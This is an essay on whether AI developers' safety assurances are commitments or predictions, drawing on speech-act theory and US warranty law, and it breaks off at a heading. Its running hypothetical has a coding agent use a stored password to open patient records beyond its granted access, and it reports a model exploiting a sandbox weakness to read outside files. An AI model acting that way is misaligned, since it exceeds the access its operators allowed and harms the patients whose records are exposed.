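# Safety assurances as commitments rather than predictions in AI deployment

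## What a safety assurance is and how it differs from a forecast

A safety assurance is a statement by the developer or deployer of an AI system that the system is safe in some respect, or that the company will keep it safe, intended for other people to rely on. Companies make such statements on product pages, in the technical documents published with new models, in contracts and in policies addressed to the public. A forecast is a statement of how likely an event is, and is judged by its accuracy over many cases. An assurance and a forecast can concern the same event and use mostly the same words, but the speaker does something different in making each, and therefore has different things to answer for afterwards.

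The difference between an assurance and a forecast is especially awkward for AI developers, because they learn how their models behave mainly by testing them. Tests measure how often a model behaves in a certain way, but customers and governments mostly want to hear that a system is safe.

### Assertives and commissives

The modern study of what people do by speaking goes back to the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, whose *How to Do Things with Words* appeared in 1962. Someone who says "I resign" is resigning, not describing a resignation. Philosophers call this a speech act. They also count statements, warnings and predictions as speech acts, because stating something is an act just as promising it is.

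The wording of a sentence often leaves open which act the speaker is performing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future," which may be a prediction, a command or a threat. All three have the same content but differ in force, meaning the way the speaker intends the hearer to take the sentence.

John Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* sorts speech acts into five classes, partly by whether the words are supposed to match the world or the world is supposed to match the words. Predictions, like reports and descriptions, are assertives (the paper calls them "representatives"). An assertive states how things are, so it is wrong if the world doesn't match it. Promises and pledges are commissives, which bind the speaker to some future conduct. If a promise isn't matched by what happens, the speaker should have made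 the world match.

Searle borrowed an illustration from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes around a supermarket with a shopping list from his wife, while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. At the exit, the two lists are identical. If "bacon" is on both lists but the man picked up pork chops, the detective can correct his record by changing "bacon" to "pork chops." The shopper can't fix his mistake by changing his list, because he still doesn't have the bacon his wife wanted.

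Several verbs common in writing about safety can express a claim, a commitment or both. To assure someone can mean to tell them firmly that something is true, usually because they have shown some doubt ("I assure you the door is locked"), or to promise to do something ("I assure you I'll lock it"). To guarantee is to do both. A shop that guarantees a washing machine for five years states that the machine will last that long and promises to repair or replace it if it doesn't. To warrant means much the same in a legal setting.

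An inspector who certifies a lift makes a factual claim about it, which may be false, but also changes the lift's status, because the owner may now let people ride in it. Similarly, in Searle's example, when a baseball umpire calls a runner out, the runner is out for the purposes of the game, even if the call was wrong. Such acts require an institution that gives the speaker the authority to perform them. A developer that "certifies" its own model without such an institution has only made a claim, and perhaps a promise.

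### The hospital example

Suppose a company sells hospitals a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software for long stretches without supervision. One hospital gives it access to the billing system but not to patient records. The company has told the hospital, "The agent will not act outside the systems you give it access to." Its engineers might instead have said, "We put the chance of the agent acting outside those systems at 1 in 1,000 per hospital per year."

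Context makes the company's sentence more than a prediction, though on its own it could be one, like the sentence about punctuality. The company knows far more about the agent than the hospital does, wants the sale, and expects the hospital to rely on the sentence when deciding what to connect. A hospital would reasonably hear both a claim about how the agent is built (something confines it) and a promise that it will stay confined. Either can fail without the other. If nothing ever confined the agent, the claim was false when the company made the sale, even if the agent never strays. If the confinement was sound but a later update loosened it, the company broke its promise, although its claim was true when made.

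Suppose the agent, halfway through a billing task, finds a stored password and uses it to open the patient-records database. The company has breached its assurance to that hospital, because "will not" allows no exceptions. The forecast can still be correct, since with many customers some incidents are to be expected. If the company serves 1,000 hospitals and incidents at different hospitals are independent, the forecast implies an average of one incident a year, and the chance of at least one in any given year is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A company whose forecast is exactly right should therefore expect to breach its assurance to at least one hospital in most years.

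Only many cases together can provide evidence against the forecast. If the forecast were right and incidents were independent, the probability of ten incidents in one year among those 1,000 hospitals would be roughly one in nine million. That many would be a good reason to abandon either the forecast or the assumption of independence, since one faulty update sent everywhere on the same night could cause all ten. A single hospital cannot do this check, because it observes only one case a year and, if the engineers are right, will wait about a thousand years for an incident.

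After an incident, the engineers may want to revise their figure, but they don't owe the hospital anything for the incident alone, because they said it might happen. The company that gave the assurance can't say that. The hospital can ask it to explain what went wrong and close the gap, and perhaps to pay for the damage, though how far the law backs those demands is a separate matter. Like the shopper, and unlike the detective, the company can't correct its mistake by rewording its claim. Changing the website to "will rarely act outside" would only limit what it tells the next customer.

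An assurance is also harder to withdraw beforehand than a forecast. A forecaster can drop a forecast whenever the evidence changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a speaker can likewise take back a claim, but needs the recipient's permission to withdraw a promise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), the duties that promises create are voluntary and owed only to those who received the promise, whereas everyone owes everyone the duty not to harm. The company therefore owes it to the hospitals it addressed to keep its word. A patient whose records the agent opened received no assurance, though the patient may have other complaints.

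The company still needs the estimate. If it said the agent "will not" do something without ever having tried to work out how often the agent does it, the assurance was defective, even if, by luck, a year passes without an incident.

### What AI developers say, and to whom

Real statements about AI safety seldom come marked as assertions or promises, and they go to very different audiences.

Marketing claims are addressed to anyone who might buy. When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it called the model its most aligned frontier model yet, where "aligned" means roughly that a model behaves as its developers intend. This assertion compares the model with Anthropic's earlier ones but does not promise any particular behavior. The hospital company's sentence is much more definite than most marketing.

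A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Its findings are for researchers, regulators and careful customers. Anthropic reported that an outside testing partner saw its model Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. The hospital company says its agent will not do something very similar, whereas Anthropic was reporting what happened in a test. Anthropic is responsible for the accuracy of that report, but it did not promise that the model would never do such a thing again, and a customer who reads the finding has, if anything, been warned.

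A risk report, in which a developer publishes its argument for how large the risks from its models are, comes closest to a forecast. In a pilot report from October 2025, Anthropic judged the risk that its models would contribute to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions to be very low but not completely negligible. This estimate is hard to score because it is given in words rather than numbers.

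Framework promises have the form "we will not deploy unless." Developers make them to the public and governments in frontier AI frameworks, the protocols they publish for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from their most capable models. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework contains a conditional commissive of this kind, a promise to have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying any model that reaches the capability level OpenAI calls "High."

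It can be hard to tell from a company's conduct whether it is keeping a promise of this kind. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that OpenAI called off the model's October 2026 release after it failed safety and alignment tests, including on honesty. A conditional promise would require that decision, but a company can also hold back a model without having promised to.

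It can also be unclear whether an announcement makes a commitment. According to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Searle pointed out that every announcement is also a statement, an order or some other act. Amodei's at least reported a decision. Anthropic could resume releases next month without breaking its word, unless it also invited people to count on the pause lasting until the measures catch up.

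Contract terms are addressed to a particular customer, and they often take commitments away. Under its terms for individual users in 2025, OpenAI supplied ChatGPT "as is" and declined to warrant that the service would be accurate or free of errors. The hospital company could likewise say "will not" on its website but supply its system "as is" under the contract.

A signed declaration can be a commitment or an assertion. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures for complying with the EU's AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. By signing, the companies made commitments about their future conduct. An engineer who signs a statement that certain tests took place is making an assertion about the past.

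### The case for giving only probabilities

There is a serious argument that the hospital company should never have said "will not" and that an honest developer should offer only probabilities.

In aviation and nuclear power, engineers support a claim of safety with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. These arguments depend on precise specifications and components that behave the same way every time. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why AI systems lack much of this support. Developers discover what a model can do after training it, and some failures appear only in conditions close to real use. Often there is no settled right answer to test against, so evaluators compare the system with whatever it replaces, and the reasoning becomes statistical. The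 supplier of the underlying model may also change it without the application's owner having any say, leaving evidence about a system that no longer exists. A company that builds a hospital agent on another company's model is in this position. It has only statistical evidence, which cannot establish that the agent will not do something.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one standard account on which people can promise only future things that they control, or at least cannot promise something that speaker and hearer both plainly see is beyond the speaker's control. The company does not control its agent's choices the way a person controls whether they turn up for lunch. A number is also more useful to a buyer. If a breach would cost the hospital $2 million, a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of one means an expected loss of $2,000 a year, which the hospital can compare with the agent's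 benefits or a rival's figure. It cannot do that calculation with "will not."

Control over an event matters less to a promise than it may seem. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, argued in *Lecture VIII* of *The Common Law* (1881) that a person can make a legally binding promise that it will rain tomorrow. He described a promise as "simply an accepted assurance" that something will come to pass, and held that the person who gives it takes on the risk of the event, within limits. Power over the event is a matter of degree. A rich man has nearly complete power over whether he pays a hundred dollars, less over whether somebody else paints a picture, and none over the rain. On this view, the company must be ready to bear the consequences if the agent strays, but it does not need to know that the agent never will.

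Holmes allowed that in morals, as opposed to law, a promise may bind the promisor only to what they can control. This concession matters because compensating the hospital does not make a patient's records private again. But unlike the weather, an AI agent is partly under the company's control. The company decides which passwords the agent can reach and whether a supplier's update goes live before anyone has tested it, and much of what the hospital wants from the assurance depends on decisions like these.

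A company can give both a probability and a commitment. It could say: "We estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance of an incident per year. We will test every update before you get it, tell you within a day if the agent does something it shouldn't, and pay for the repair." Advocates of giving probabilities are right that a hospital may hear a bare "will not" as certainty when the company has only a good test record and a willingness to pay. But if developers gave only probabilities, each hospital would bear the cost of its own incident unless some other rule shifted it, and a company whose estimate was ten times too low could keep quoting it until someone recorded enough incidents to prove it wrong.

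## What a speaker takes on by giving an assurance

Suppose the company does tell the hospital that its agent "will not act outside the systems you give it access to." Philosophers have several accounts of what a speaker takes on with a sentence like that. Shapiro explains in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion* that many of these accounts start from the idea that asserting something changes where the speaker stands with other people until the speaker takes the assertion back. Some philosophers think the change is that the speaker becomes liable to a penalty if the statement is false, and others think it is that the speaker acquires a duty to defend the statement. Which view is right affects what the hospital can ask of the company and whether it has to wait for an incident before asking.

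### Penalties and reasons

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, writing around 1900, took the affidavit as his model of assertion. Someone who swears an affidavit before a notary or magistrate deliberately accepts a penalty if the statement turns out to be false. Peirce thought every assertion works this way, usually with lower stakes. In ordinary conversation the penalty isn't stated in advance, and it is mostly some loss of one's reputation for telling the truth. Peirce thought that a statement with no penalty for falsehood was not a real assertion. *Peirce on Assertion, Speech Acts, and Taking Responsibility* (Boyd, 2016) quotes his example of the polite phrase "I am perfectly delighted to see you," which nobody relies on because nobody suffers for saying it falsely. Some of what companies say about how deeply they care about safety probably isn't real assertion in this sense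 either.

On Peirce's view, the hospital company becomes liable to a penalty when it gives the assurance, and incurs that penalty when the agent opens the patient-records database. Peirce allowed for a "definite and sufficient excuse," and the company would presumably offer its careful testing as one. That isn't a very good excuse here, because the company said "will not" even though the engineers had estimated in advance that incidents would happen.

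On Peirce's account, as Shapiro points out, a speaker who turns out to be wrong has to put up with the consequences but need not compensate the people who believed the statement. For example, the hospital can think less of the company and warn other hospitals. The penalty also doesn't explain why the company should have to give reasons for its assurance. Shapiro imagines a detective who declares, "I'll eat my hat if it turns out Smith isn't guilty." If someone produces apparent proof that Smith is innocent, the detective has to answer it or eat the hat, but if someone only asks for the evidence against Smith, the detective can say, "Just wait and you'll see." That answer would not satisfy a hospital that asked how the company knows the agent will stay in the billing system.

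In a 1983 paper, the American philosopher Robert Brandom argued that asserting something includes taking on a duty to justify it if challenged. The speaker also licenses other people to repeat the claim on the speaker's authority. When the hospital's board asks its IT director whether the agent can access patient records, the director may say no on the company's authority and, if the board challenges the answer, refer the board to the company. The company must then respond. It can describe the access controls, report what its testers observed, refer the question to the supplier of the underlying model, show that the board has no good basis for its challenge, or withdraw the claim.

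Philosophers who accept this picture disagree about what counts as a challenge. Brandom meant a contrary claim with an equal right to a hearing, such as a security researcher's report that she got the agent to leave the billing system. Michael Rescorla would count any request for justification. Rescorla's version seems better for safety assurances. A hospital deciding whether to connect the agent has a question but no contrary claim, and it would be odd if the company had to show its evidence only to people who had already found a fault.

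A company may refuse to show its evidence, perhaps because it is confidential. Shapiro discusses an employee who warns a colleague that layoffs are about two weeks away but refuses to explain how they know. Brandom called this kind of claim a bare assertion. The speaker disowns the duty to justify the claim but still has it, and people can get away with this only because most speakers are usually prepared to back up what they say. If every developer kept its evidence to itself, the IT director would gain nothing by referring the board to the company.

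Brandom's license to repeat has limits. In *Commitment and Obligation in Speech Act Theory*, Ball considers a hearer who repeats a lie in good faith. The hearer can blame the liar, but that is an excuse, and people need excuses only when they have done something wrong. A translator who renders the same lie into another language needs no excuse, because the translator has asserted nothing. An IT director who tells patients "the agent can't reach your records" is in the hearer's position. A more careful director would say "the company has told us that the agent can't reach your records", which is closer to what the translator does.

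### Making something so, and making good

In *Asserting and Promising*, Watson (2004) distinguishes asserting something, which makes the speaker responsible for the claim being defensible, from promising it, which commits the speaker to making it true. Suppose a company sells an AI agent with the assurance that it will stay in the billing system. The company has excellent evidence at the time that its access controls work, but the agent later gets out through a flaw that no tester could reasonably have found. If the assurance was an assertion, the company did nothing wrong, because the claim was defensible when it was made, although the company now has to give it up. If the assurance was a promise, the company failed, because it had undertaken to keep the agent in the billing system.

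Peirce and others have compared asserting to guaranteeing, but Shapiro warns against taking the comparison too far, citing Watson's point that a real guarantee includes a commitment to compensate people if the product is not as advertised. Neither an assertion nor a promise obviously includes that commitment. The hospital may feel that "will not" implies "and we'll pay if it does," but the company has not said so. Unless the law requires the company to pay for the repair, a hospital that wants that commitment should get the company to state it.

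The linguist Bart Geurts tried to explain every speech act as creating a commitment. *Intention and commitment in speech acts* (Harris, 2019) describes this commitment as a relation between two people and a proposition, which Geurts writes as C<sub>a,b</sub>p. The speaker, *a*, owes it to *b* to act consistently with *p* being true. *b* may then act on *p* and hold *a* responsible for the consequences if *p* turns out to be false. In an assertion, the speaker only has to act as if *p* were already true or bound to happen. In a promise, *p* is also one of the speaker's goals, and Geurts calls such commitments "telic".

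Here *a* is the company, *b* is the hospital and *p* is that the agent stays in the billing system. Peirce's account lets the hospital think less of the company, and Geurts's also lets it hold the company responsible for what happened to the hospital. On Geurts's theory, if the company has only asserted *p*, it seems to be acting as though *p* were false when it keeps a team on call in case the agent strays, but if keeping the agent in is a goal, having that team is good planning. This gives developers a reason to present confinement as something they are working to maintain rather than as a settled fact.

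Harris thinks Geurts has left out what speakers intend and hearers understand. If both sides came to believe that the company had said the opposite of what it said, the original commitment would still exist on Geurts's theory, but it would not affect what anyone did. Harris also points out that a hearer can mistake a prediction for a promise. If a salesperson says "it'll stay in billing" only as a prediction and the hospital takes it as the company's promise, then on Harris's view the hospital has misunderstood. That seems fair for a remark over lunch but less convincing for a sentence on a product page, since the company chose the wording, knew who would read it and had plenty of time to add "we expect."

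### Why an assurance is a reason to believe

Richard Moran's work is about what the hearer gets from an assurance, whereas the accounts so far concern what the speaker owes. In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), Moran argued that telling someone something gives them a reason to believe it that differs in kind from ordinary evidence, because the speaker openly assumes responsibility for its truth. A review of his later book, *The Exchange of Words*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example that watching me walk to the fridge gives you evidence that there is beer in it, but if I tell you there is beer in the fridge, you can complain to me when there isn't.

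The hospital might similarly learn that the company uses the agent on its own payroll system. That would be decent evidence that the company trusts its agent, perhaps better than anything on its website. But if the agent then strayed at the hospital, the hospital would have no grounds for complaint, because the company was not telling it anything by using the agent for payroll.

The reviewer accepts that people sometimes give assurances in Moran's sense but doubts that they are so different from evidence. A hearer can infer that the speaker would not have given them a right to complain without good grounds, which is an ordinary inference from evidence. People who merely overhear can make the same inference. According to the review, only the person addressed gets the right to complain on Moran's view, but a bystander gets the same reason to believe, much as a driver can expect other cars to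 keep roughly to the speed limit without having any power to fine them. A patient who reads what the company told the hospital is such a bystander. The strength of the patient's reason, like the hospital's, depends on how much the company wants to avoid a complaint.

Nickel raises a more basic objection in *Assurance views of testimony*, which is that a verbal guarantee on its own does nothing for the hearer's knowledge, because the speaker could be lying, careless or incompetent. If the company never tested the agent, saying "will not" gives the hospital someone to blame but no better reason to think the records are safe.

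The usual reply is that assurance works together with trust, since the hearer also needs reason to think that the speaker is honest and competent. But trust may then be enough on its own, and the assurance may add nothing. Nickel answers this objection with an example, following the philosopher Edward Hinchman. Henrik wonders whether the leftovers in the fridge are still edible, and a device that reads Serena's thoughts shows him that she believes they are. He trusts her, but he can't safely conclude that he should eat them, because he may have stricter standards than she does (perhaps he recently had food poisoning). If Serena knows about the food poisoning and *tells* him the food is fine, she takes responsibility for its being fine by his standards.

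This describes well what a hospital needs from a developer. An internal slide on which engineers have written "confinement OK" is like the reading from Henrik's device. It shows what the engineers believe, by whatever standard they use for a product demo. An assurance to a hospital has to be good enough for someone who holds patient records, and the company can't excuse itself later by saying it meant something looser.

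Even a trusted speaker can be a bad source. Nickel gives the example of Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist whose colleagues relied on his data for years. He was a dean with a reputation to protect, and journals had vetted his work, but in 2011 it emerged that he had based much of his research on fraudulent data. Nickel concludes that where standards are high, as in science, reasonable reliance requires substantial independent checks. A hospital's standards ought to be high too, so even though the assurance settles who must answer for a failure, the hospital still has to look at the evidence or find someone who can.

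### Guaranteeing without asserting

The philosopher Peter Pagin argued in a 2004 paper that people can commit themselves to the truth of a claim without asserting it. In his view, someone who says "I guarantee that p" or "I hereby commit myself to the truth of p" takes responsibility for p but does not seem to be asserting it. If Pagin is right, asserting something is not simply committing oneself to its truth.

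John MacFarlane, who is sympathetic to commitment accounts, described another case that is awkward for them. He imagines hiring a lawyer to defend him in a criminal trial and having her sign a contract that commits her to vindicating his innocence against all challenges. She can sign without asserting that he is innocent, so she could tell her family that he is guilty without contradicting herself.

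Defenders of commitment accounts respond to these cases differently. Boyd argues that Peirce never thought assertion was the only speech act that involves responsibility, and that speech acts differ in *what* the speaker takes responsibility for. The lawyer would then answer for something other than her client's innocence. MacFarlane himself suggests that she lacks what Brandom called authority, because her contract does not entitle anyone else to say that the client is innocent. Shapiro adds that she couldn't fix this by writing such an entitlement into the contract. A speaker can take on a duty by declaring it, but cannot make other people's beliefs well founded in the same way.

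A press officer employed to defend a company's agent may privately have doubts about it, as a lawyer may about her client's case, but this doesn't excuse the company itself. If its engineers wrote to one another that the agent regularly gets out of the billing system while the website said that it won't, the hospital would rightly call this deceit. The lawyer escapes that charge because everybody in the courtroom knows what her job is, and because a prosecutor puts the other side. Nobody does that when a hospital reads a product page. The company also wants the hospital to believe the statement and repeat it to its board, so it claims an authority that the lawyer doesn't.

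Some safety documents are closer to advocacy. If a developer asks a team to make the best argument that a model is safe enough to release, the result is like a lawyer's brief. It may be useful, as long as readers know this and someone else has the job of attacking the argument. It becomes a problem if the developer then publishes it as its own considered view.

Pagin's cases also have an honest commercial use. The company could say, "We don't claim that the agent will never stray, but if it does, we'll pay for the repair." It would then be committed to paying without having vouched for the agent's behavior.

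### What hedges remove

Developers seldom say "will not" without qualification. They say "we believe," "to our knowledge" or "low risk," and each of these phrases weakens the assurance in a different way.

A company that says "we believe the agent will not act outside the billing system" strictly answers for having that belief, and no longer for the agent. It still needs decent grounds, because it knows a hospital has no use for a vendor's groundless beliefs. The hedge may remove less responsibility than it appears to. Shapiro describes the philosopher Mitchell Green's view that even a plain assertion stakes the speaker's credibility on *believing with justification*, not on being right. If Green is correct, "we believe" mainly makes explicit what the company was already risking. Courts have their own tests for statements of opinion.

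A company that says "To our knowledge, the agent has never left the systems it was given" takes responsibility for incidents that anyone at the company has heard of, but not for others. It also implies that it has tried to find out about incidents. If it never collected incident reports, the statement is true but misleading.

"Low risk" works differently because it changes the claim itself. The company asserts without reservation that the risk is low, and one incident doesn't prove it wrong. Ten incidents in a year among 1,000 hospitals would be strong evidence against a figure of 1 in 1,000, but a company that gave no figure can reply that ten is still low, so hospitals should ask for a figure.

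The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews remarks that a hedged assertion is still an assertion but that "hedged assurances are impossible." That is right in the sense that a company that says "we believe the agent will stay in billing" has not assured anyone that it will. But the company can have assured the hospital, without a hedge, of something smaller, namely that it holds this belief and has good reasons for it.

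A company can also hedge about an outcome without weakening its promises about conduct. "We believe the agent will stay in billing, and we will test every update" is a full promise about the tests. To weaken that promise, the company would have to write something like "we intend to test every update." The philosopher Berislav Marušić told Marshall, in *Evidence, Agency and Bad Faith*, that "I intend to go" usually expresses something less than an outright intention, and a careful customer will notice the same weakening in a policy document.

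A speaker can also make a claim and bluntly tell people not to rely on it. Shapiro considers a speaker who says, roughly, "I wouldn't put any stock in this if I were you, but it's true." On Brandom's account, this person has still made the claim and has to defend it, though the hearer now has a reason not to rely on it. A developer that calls its agent safe but says nobody should rely on that statement has mostly made things harder for its customers.

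### What retraction does

A hedge limits an assurance at the start, while a retraction ends one that already exists. Ball stresses that retracting a claim ends the speaker's commitment from then on, but does not erase the commitment they had before. If the company gave the hospital its assurance in January, the agent strayed in March and the company withdrew the assurance in June, then the assurance was in force when the agent strayed. The June announcement by itself ends only the factual claim, because withdrawing the promise takes the hospital's consent.

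The company also has to make sure that the retraction reaches people. Harris observes that a speaker who says something too quietly for anyone to notice has not undertaken a commitment. It would be strange if a company could get out of one by quietly editing a web page that the hospital last read before it signed. By June the hospital has connected the agent and may have let go of its billing staff, so it needs a direct message and time to adjust.

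Brandom's account has a gap here, because the speaker's duty to defend or withdraw a claim begins when someone challenges it. If the company's own engineers discover in February that the access controls have a flaw, nobody outside knows enough to object, and the company could keep quiet without ignoring any challenge. Most people would still think it should tell the hospital. The duty to disclose a problem unprompted therefore seems to be separate, and a good assurance should spell it out.

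Retracting an assurance can damage a company's credibility even when the company does it properly. Shapiro notes that people who make claims lightly and drop them whenever someone objects may lose their authority, and others stop citing them. This shouldn't deter a developer from correcting a mistake, but it is a reason to check an assurance before giving it.

### Promising against the evidence

A company that promises an outcome while expecting some failures has a problem that retraction can't solve. In *Promising against the Evidence*, Marušić (2013) asks whether people act irresponsibly when they promise to do something despite evidence that there's a significant chance they won't. They seem insincere in saying "I will" if they believe the evidence, and irrational if they don't.

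Marušić thinks such promises can be fine when the matter is up to the promisor. He explained why to Marshall with the example of a marathon that allots its starting places by lottery. Suppose you have an 80% chance of getting a place and, if you get one, an 80% chance of running the race. A bookmaker would multiply these to get 64%, but you should treat the two numbers differently. You can't decide to win the lottery, so you plan to run *if* you get a place. Running is up to you, and it would make no sense to decide to run if you turn out to run. You should take the second number as a measure of how hard the race will be, and train. Marušić thinks that treating your own future conduct as a matter for prediction is close to what Jean-Paul Sartre called bad faith, the denial of one's own freedom.

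The hospital company's sentence covers both kinds of uncertainty. The company decides whether it tests every update. If it knows that it has skipped the tests for one update in twenty under deadline pressure, it should still promise the hospital that it will test the next one, not say that it "probably" will. It should then hire more testers or stop setting such deadlines. Whether the agent finds a way around well-tested controls is more like the lottery, so Marušić's argument does not justify promising, against the evidence, that it won't.

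D'Cruz and Kalef (2015), in *Promising to Try*, are stricter. They hold that a responsible person who sees a significant chance of failing will normally promise only to try. A friend with an unreliable car should promise to try to meet you at the station, so that you know to have a taxi number ready. An Olympic luger whose young daughter begs her to promise a gold medal can say, "I can't promise you I'll win, but I promise to try," and nobody would doubt her commitment. But they also describe a car salesman who takes a deposit on Friday and promises only to try to hold the car until Monday, which is slippery because only a better offer is likely to stop him.

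"We will try to keep the agent from ever leaving the billing system" is like the luger's answer, and "We will try to test every update" is like the salesman's. Marušić and his critics would probably agree about both. They disagree about cases of temptation, such as whether someone should promise to wait for a lover who is going to war when most people who make that promise break it.

These examples all involve one promise to one person, but the company makes the same promise to 1,000 hospitals. It has a 99.9% chance of keeping each promise for the year, which should satisfy even D'Cruz and Kalef, but about a 63% chance of breaking at least one. Making these promises seems responsible if the company has set aside the staff and money to put things right for any hospital it fails, since every hospital then gets either the promised result or a remedy. It's much harder to defend where no remedy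 would be adequate.

### When the model gives the assurance

When a press officer writes on the company's website that its agent "will not" do something, the hospital can hold the company to that statement, even after the officer has left. It is less clear who is responsible for the statement when the agent itself writes to a hospital administrator, "I won't open any patient records," and then opens them.

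A common view is that a model can only speak as someone's proxy. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that something can make assertions only if the people it deals with can sanction it. They conclude that language models fail this test, though people can use them to make their own assertions. A company passes easily because its customers can leave. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, take seriously the case that chatbots do make assertions, but they also find the objections weighty.

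Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, accepts the proxy view for simple transactions. If Amazon's assistant Alexa takes an order for chocolate and socks arrive, Amazon owes the apology. But Löhr also imagines a far more capable Alexa, which Amazon sells with a clear warning that it is still learning. The owner asks it to turn the oven on at six and comes home to cold food. Technicians find no defect. Amazon couldn't have predicted the failure and can't explain it, so Löhr holds that neither Amazon nor anyone else is answerable for it. The result is a "speech act responsibility gap," in which someone seems to have broken their word but no one can be held to it. Löhr would rather extend responsibility to such machines than conclude that they never really say anything.

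The oven story depends heavily on the warning. The hospital received no such warning, and the company stated that the agent will not leave the billing system. That statement covers the incident regardless of what the agent wrote to the administrator. Löhr also agrees that a company is responsible for a defective product.

It could be unclear who is responsible when the agent makes a promise that the company never authorized, such as a promise to delete its logs every night. Still, the company gave people a system that makes promises they would naturally act on, and it could have told them which ones to disregard. Holding the agent responsible instead would do little for the hospital, because the agent can't pay for anything or change the access controls.

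### Five separate undertakings

The accounts disagree partly because a speaker can take on several things with one sentence. An AI developer's assurance can include any of five undertakings, and customers would do well to ask about each:

1. Truth. The company answers for its statement being accurate. If it says that something confines the agent and nothing does, it has failed, however sincerely it believed otherwise.
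2. Grounds. The company has evidence that is good enough for a hospital's purposes and will produce it when asked. A company that never tested its access controls fails here even if they happen to work.
3. Performance. The company will do something or bring something about. It should say which, because it may test every update faithfully and still see the agent stray.
4. Updating. The company will tell the hospital if it learns anything that undermines what it said. This lasts for as long as the hospital is relying on the assurance, and the company can break it just by staying silent.
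5. Redress. If the assurance fails, the company will repair the damage or pay for it. It can offer this without any of the others, as a shop does when it gives refunds with no questions asked.

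## Assurances as warranties and misrepresentations in private law

A hospital that asks about all five undertakings may find that the company never said anything about redress, but the law can still provide a remedy. Contract law makes some of a seller's statements terms of the sale. Tort law makes people pay for certain wrongs, including some false statements, whether or not they had a contract with the person they harmed. State attorneys general also bring consumer-protection suits, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight against OpenAI. To recover its own losses, however, a hospital usually has to bring its own case. What it must prove depends on the kind of claim, and wording that helps in one may be useless in another.

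### How a sentence becomes a warranty

An express warranty is a seller's statement of fact or promise about a product that becomes a term of the sale, so the seller is liable for it without proof of fault. In the United States, the usual starting point is section 2-313 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute. Every state except Louisiana has adopted its part on sales. Under New York's version, *Express Warranties by Affirmation, Promise, Description, Sample* (New York State Senate, 2014), a seller creates an express warranty by making an "affirmation of fact or promise" to the buyer that relates to the goods and "becomes part of the basis of the bargain."

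The company's statement to the hospital, "The agent will not act outside the systems you give it access to," is an affirmation or a promise, and probably both. The company need not have used the word "warrant" or "guarantee," or have intended to give a warranty. Harris, who thinks a salesperson's prediction stays a prediction even if the hospital takes it for a promise, might object. But a hospital can't know what a salesperson intends, and if intention were required, a company could escape almost any warranty by testifying that it never meant to give one.

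The statement must also be about the goods. The hospital company's sentence meets this requirement. "We will tell you within a day if the agent strays" is a promise about the company's own conduct, so it can bind the company as an ordinary contract term but is not a warranty about the agent. "We take safety extremely seriously" describes an attitude, so it fails this requirement whether or not it is also too vague.

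The "basis of the bargain" is the hardest part, and lawyers have long argued about whether it requires the buyer to have relied on the statement. In their official comments on 2-313 (Hawaii State Legislature, *Comments to Official Text*), the Code's drafters wrote that the buyer need not show any particular reliance. What a seller says about the goods during bargaining normally counts as part of the deal, and a seller who wants it left out needs "clear affirmative proof." A Hawaii court followed this approach when it found that a seller had breached an express warranty by delivering a crane with 24-inch treads after describing them as 30 inches wide.

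In Hawaii case law, however, advertisements did not become part of the bargain when there was no evidence that the seller had brought them into the negotiations or that the buyer had read them. An IT director relying on a product page should therefore save a copy, along with the email in which the salesperson linked to it.

Under the drafters' comments, technical specifications can create a warranty, and they can describe goods more exactly than ordinary language does. If the company attaches its system card to the contract, a statement in the card that the agent has no access to stored passwords could bind the company. A demonstration might also bind it, since sellers can warrant goods by showing a sample or model. The hospital would have to argue, though, that the company was showing how the agent behaves and not merely suggesting what it can do. An assurance given after signing can also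 be a warranty, even without further payment.

A seller who introduces a third party's statement into the bargaining can turn it into the seller's own warranty, according to the case notes in OregonLaws' *Express warranties by affirmation, promise, description, sample*. A company that hands the hospital a favorable report from an outside tester may therefore be warranting the claims in that report.

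Section 2-313 excludes from warranty statements that are "merely the seller's opinion or commendation of the goods." This exclusion covers puffery, which is praise too vague for a reasonable buyer to rely on. Judges usually consider how specific the statement is, whether anyone could check it, and how much more the seller knows than the buyer. "Our most aligned model yet" is vague and hard to check. The drafters added that "some statements or predictions" can't fairly be seen as part of the bargain, so it is doubtful whether a forecast creates a warranty.

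The California Supreme Court dealt with a safety claim of this kind in *Hauter v. Zogarts* (1975). A 13-year-old boy was practicing with the Golfing Gizmo, a golf ball attached to an elastic cord, when the ball hit him on the head and left him with brain damage. The makers had printed "Completely safe ball will not hit player" on the packaging. The court held that this was a factual description of an important characteristic of the product, and that the makers had breached an express warranty. "Completely safe" might have looked more like sales talk on its own, but the makers also stated what the ball would not do.

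A seller normally breaches a warranty on delivery, because the goods either match the description then or they don't. Under the Code, the buyer has four years from delivery to sue, even if it hasn't noticed the problem. The exception is a warranty that explicitly extends to future performance. Many courts read "explicitly" strictly, so "will not" alone may not be enough, and the hospital would do better with "will not, at any time during the three-year term." This wording also helps if the agent is sound on delivery and a later update loosens its confinement.

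### What disclaimers and caps take away

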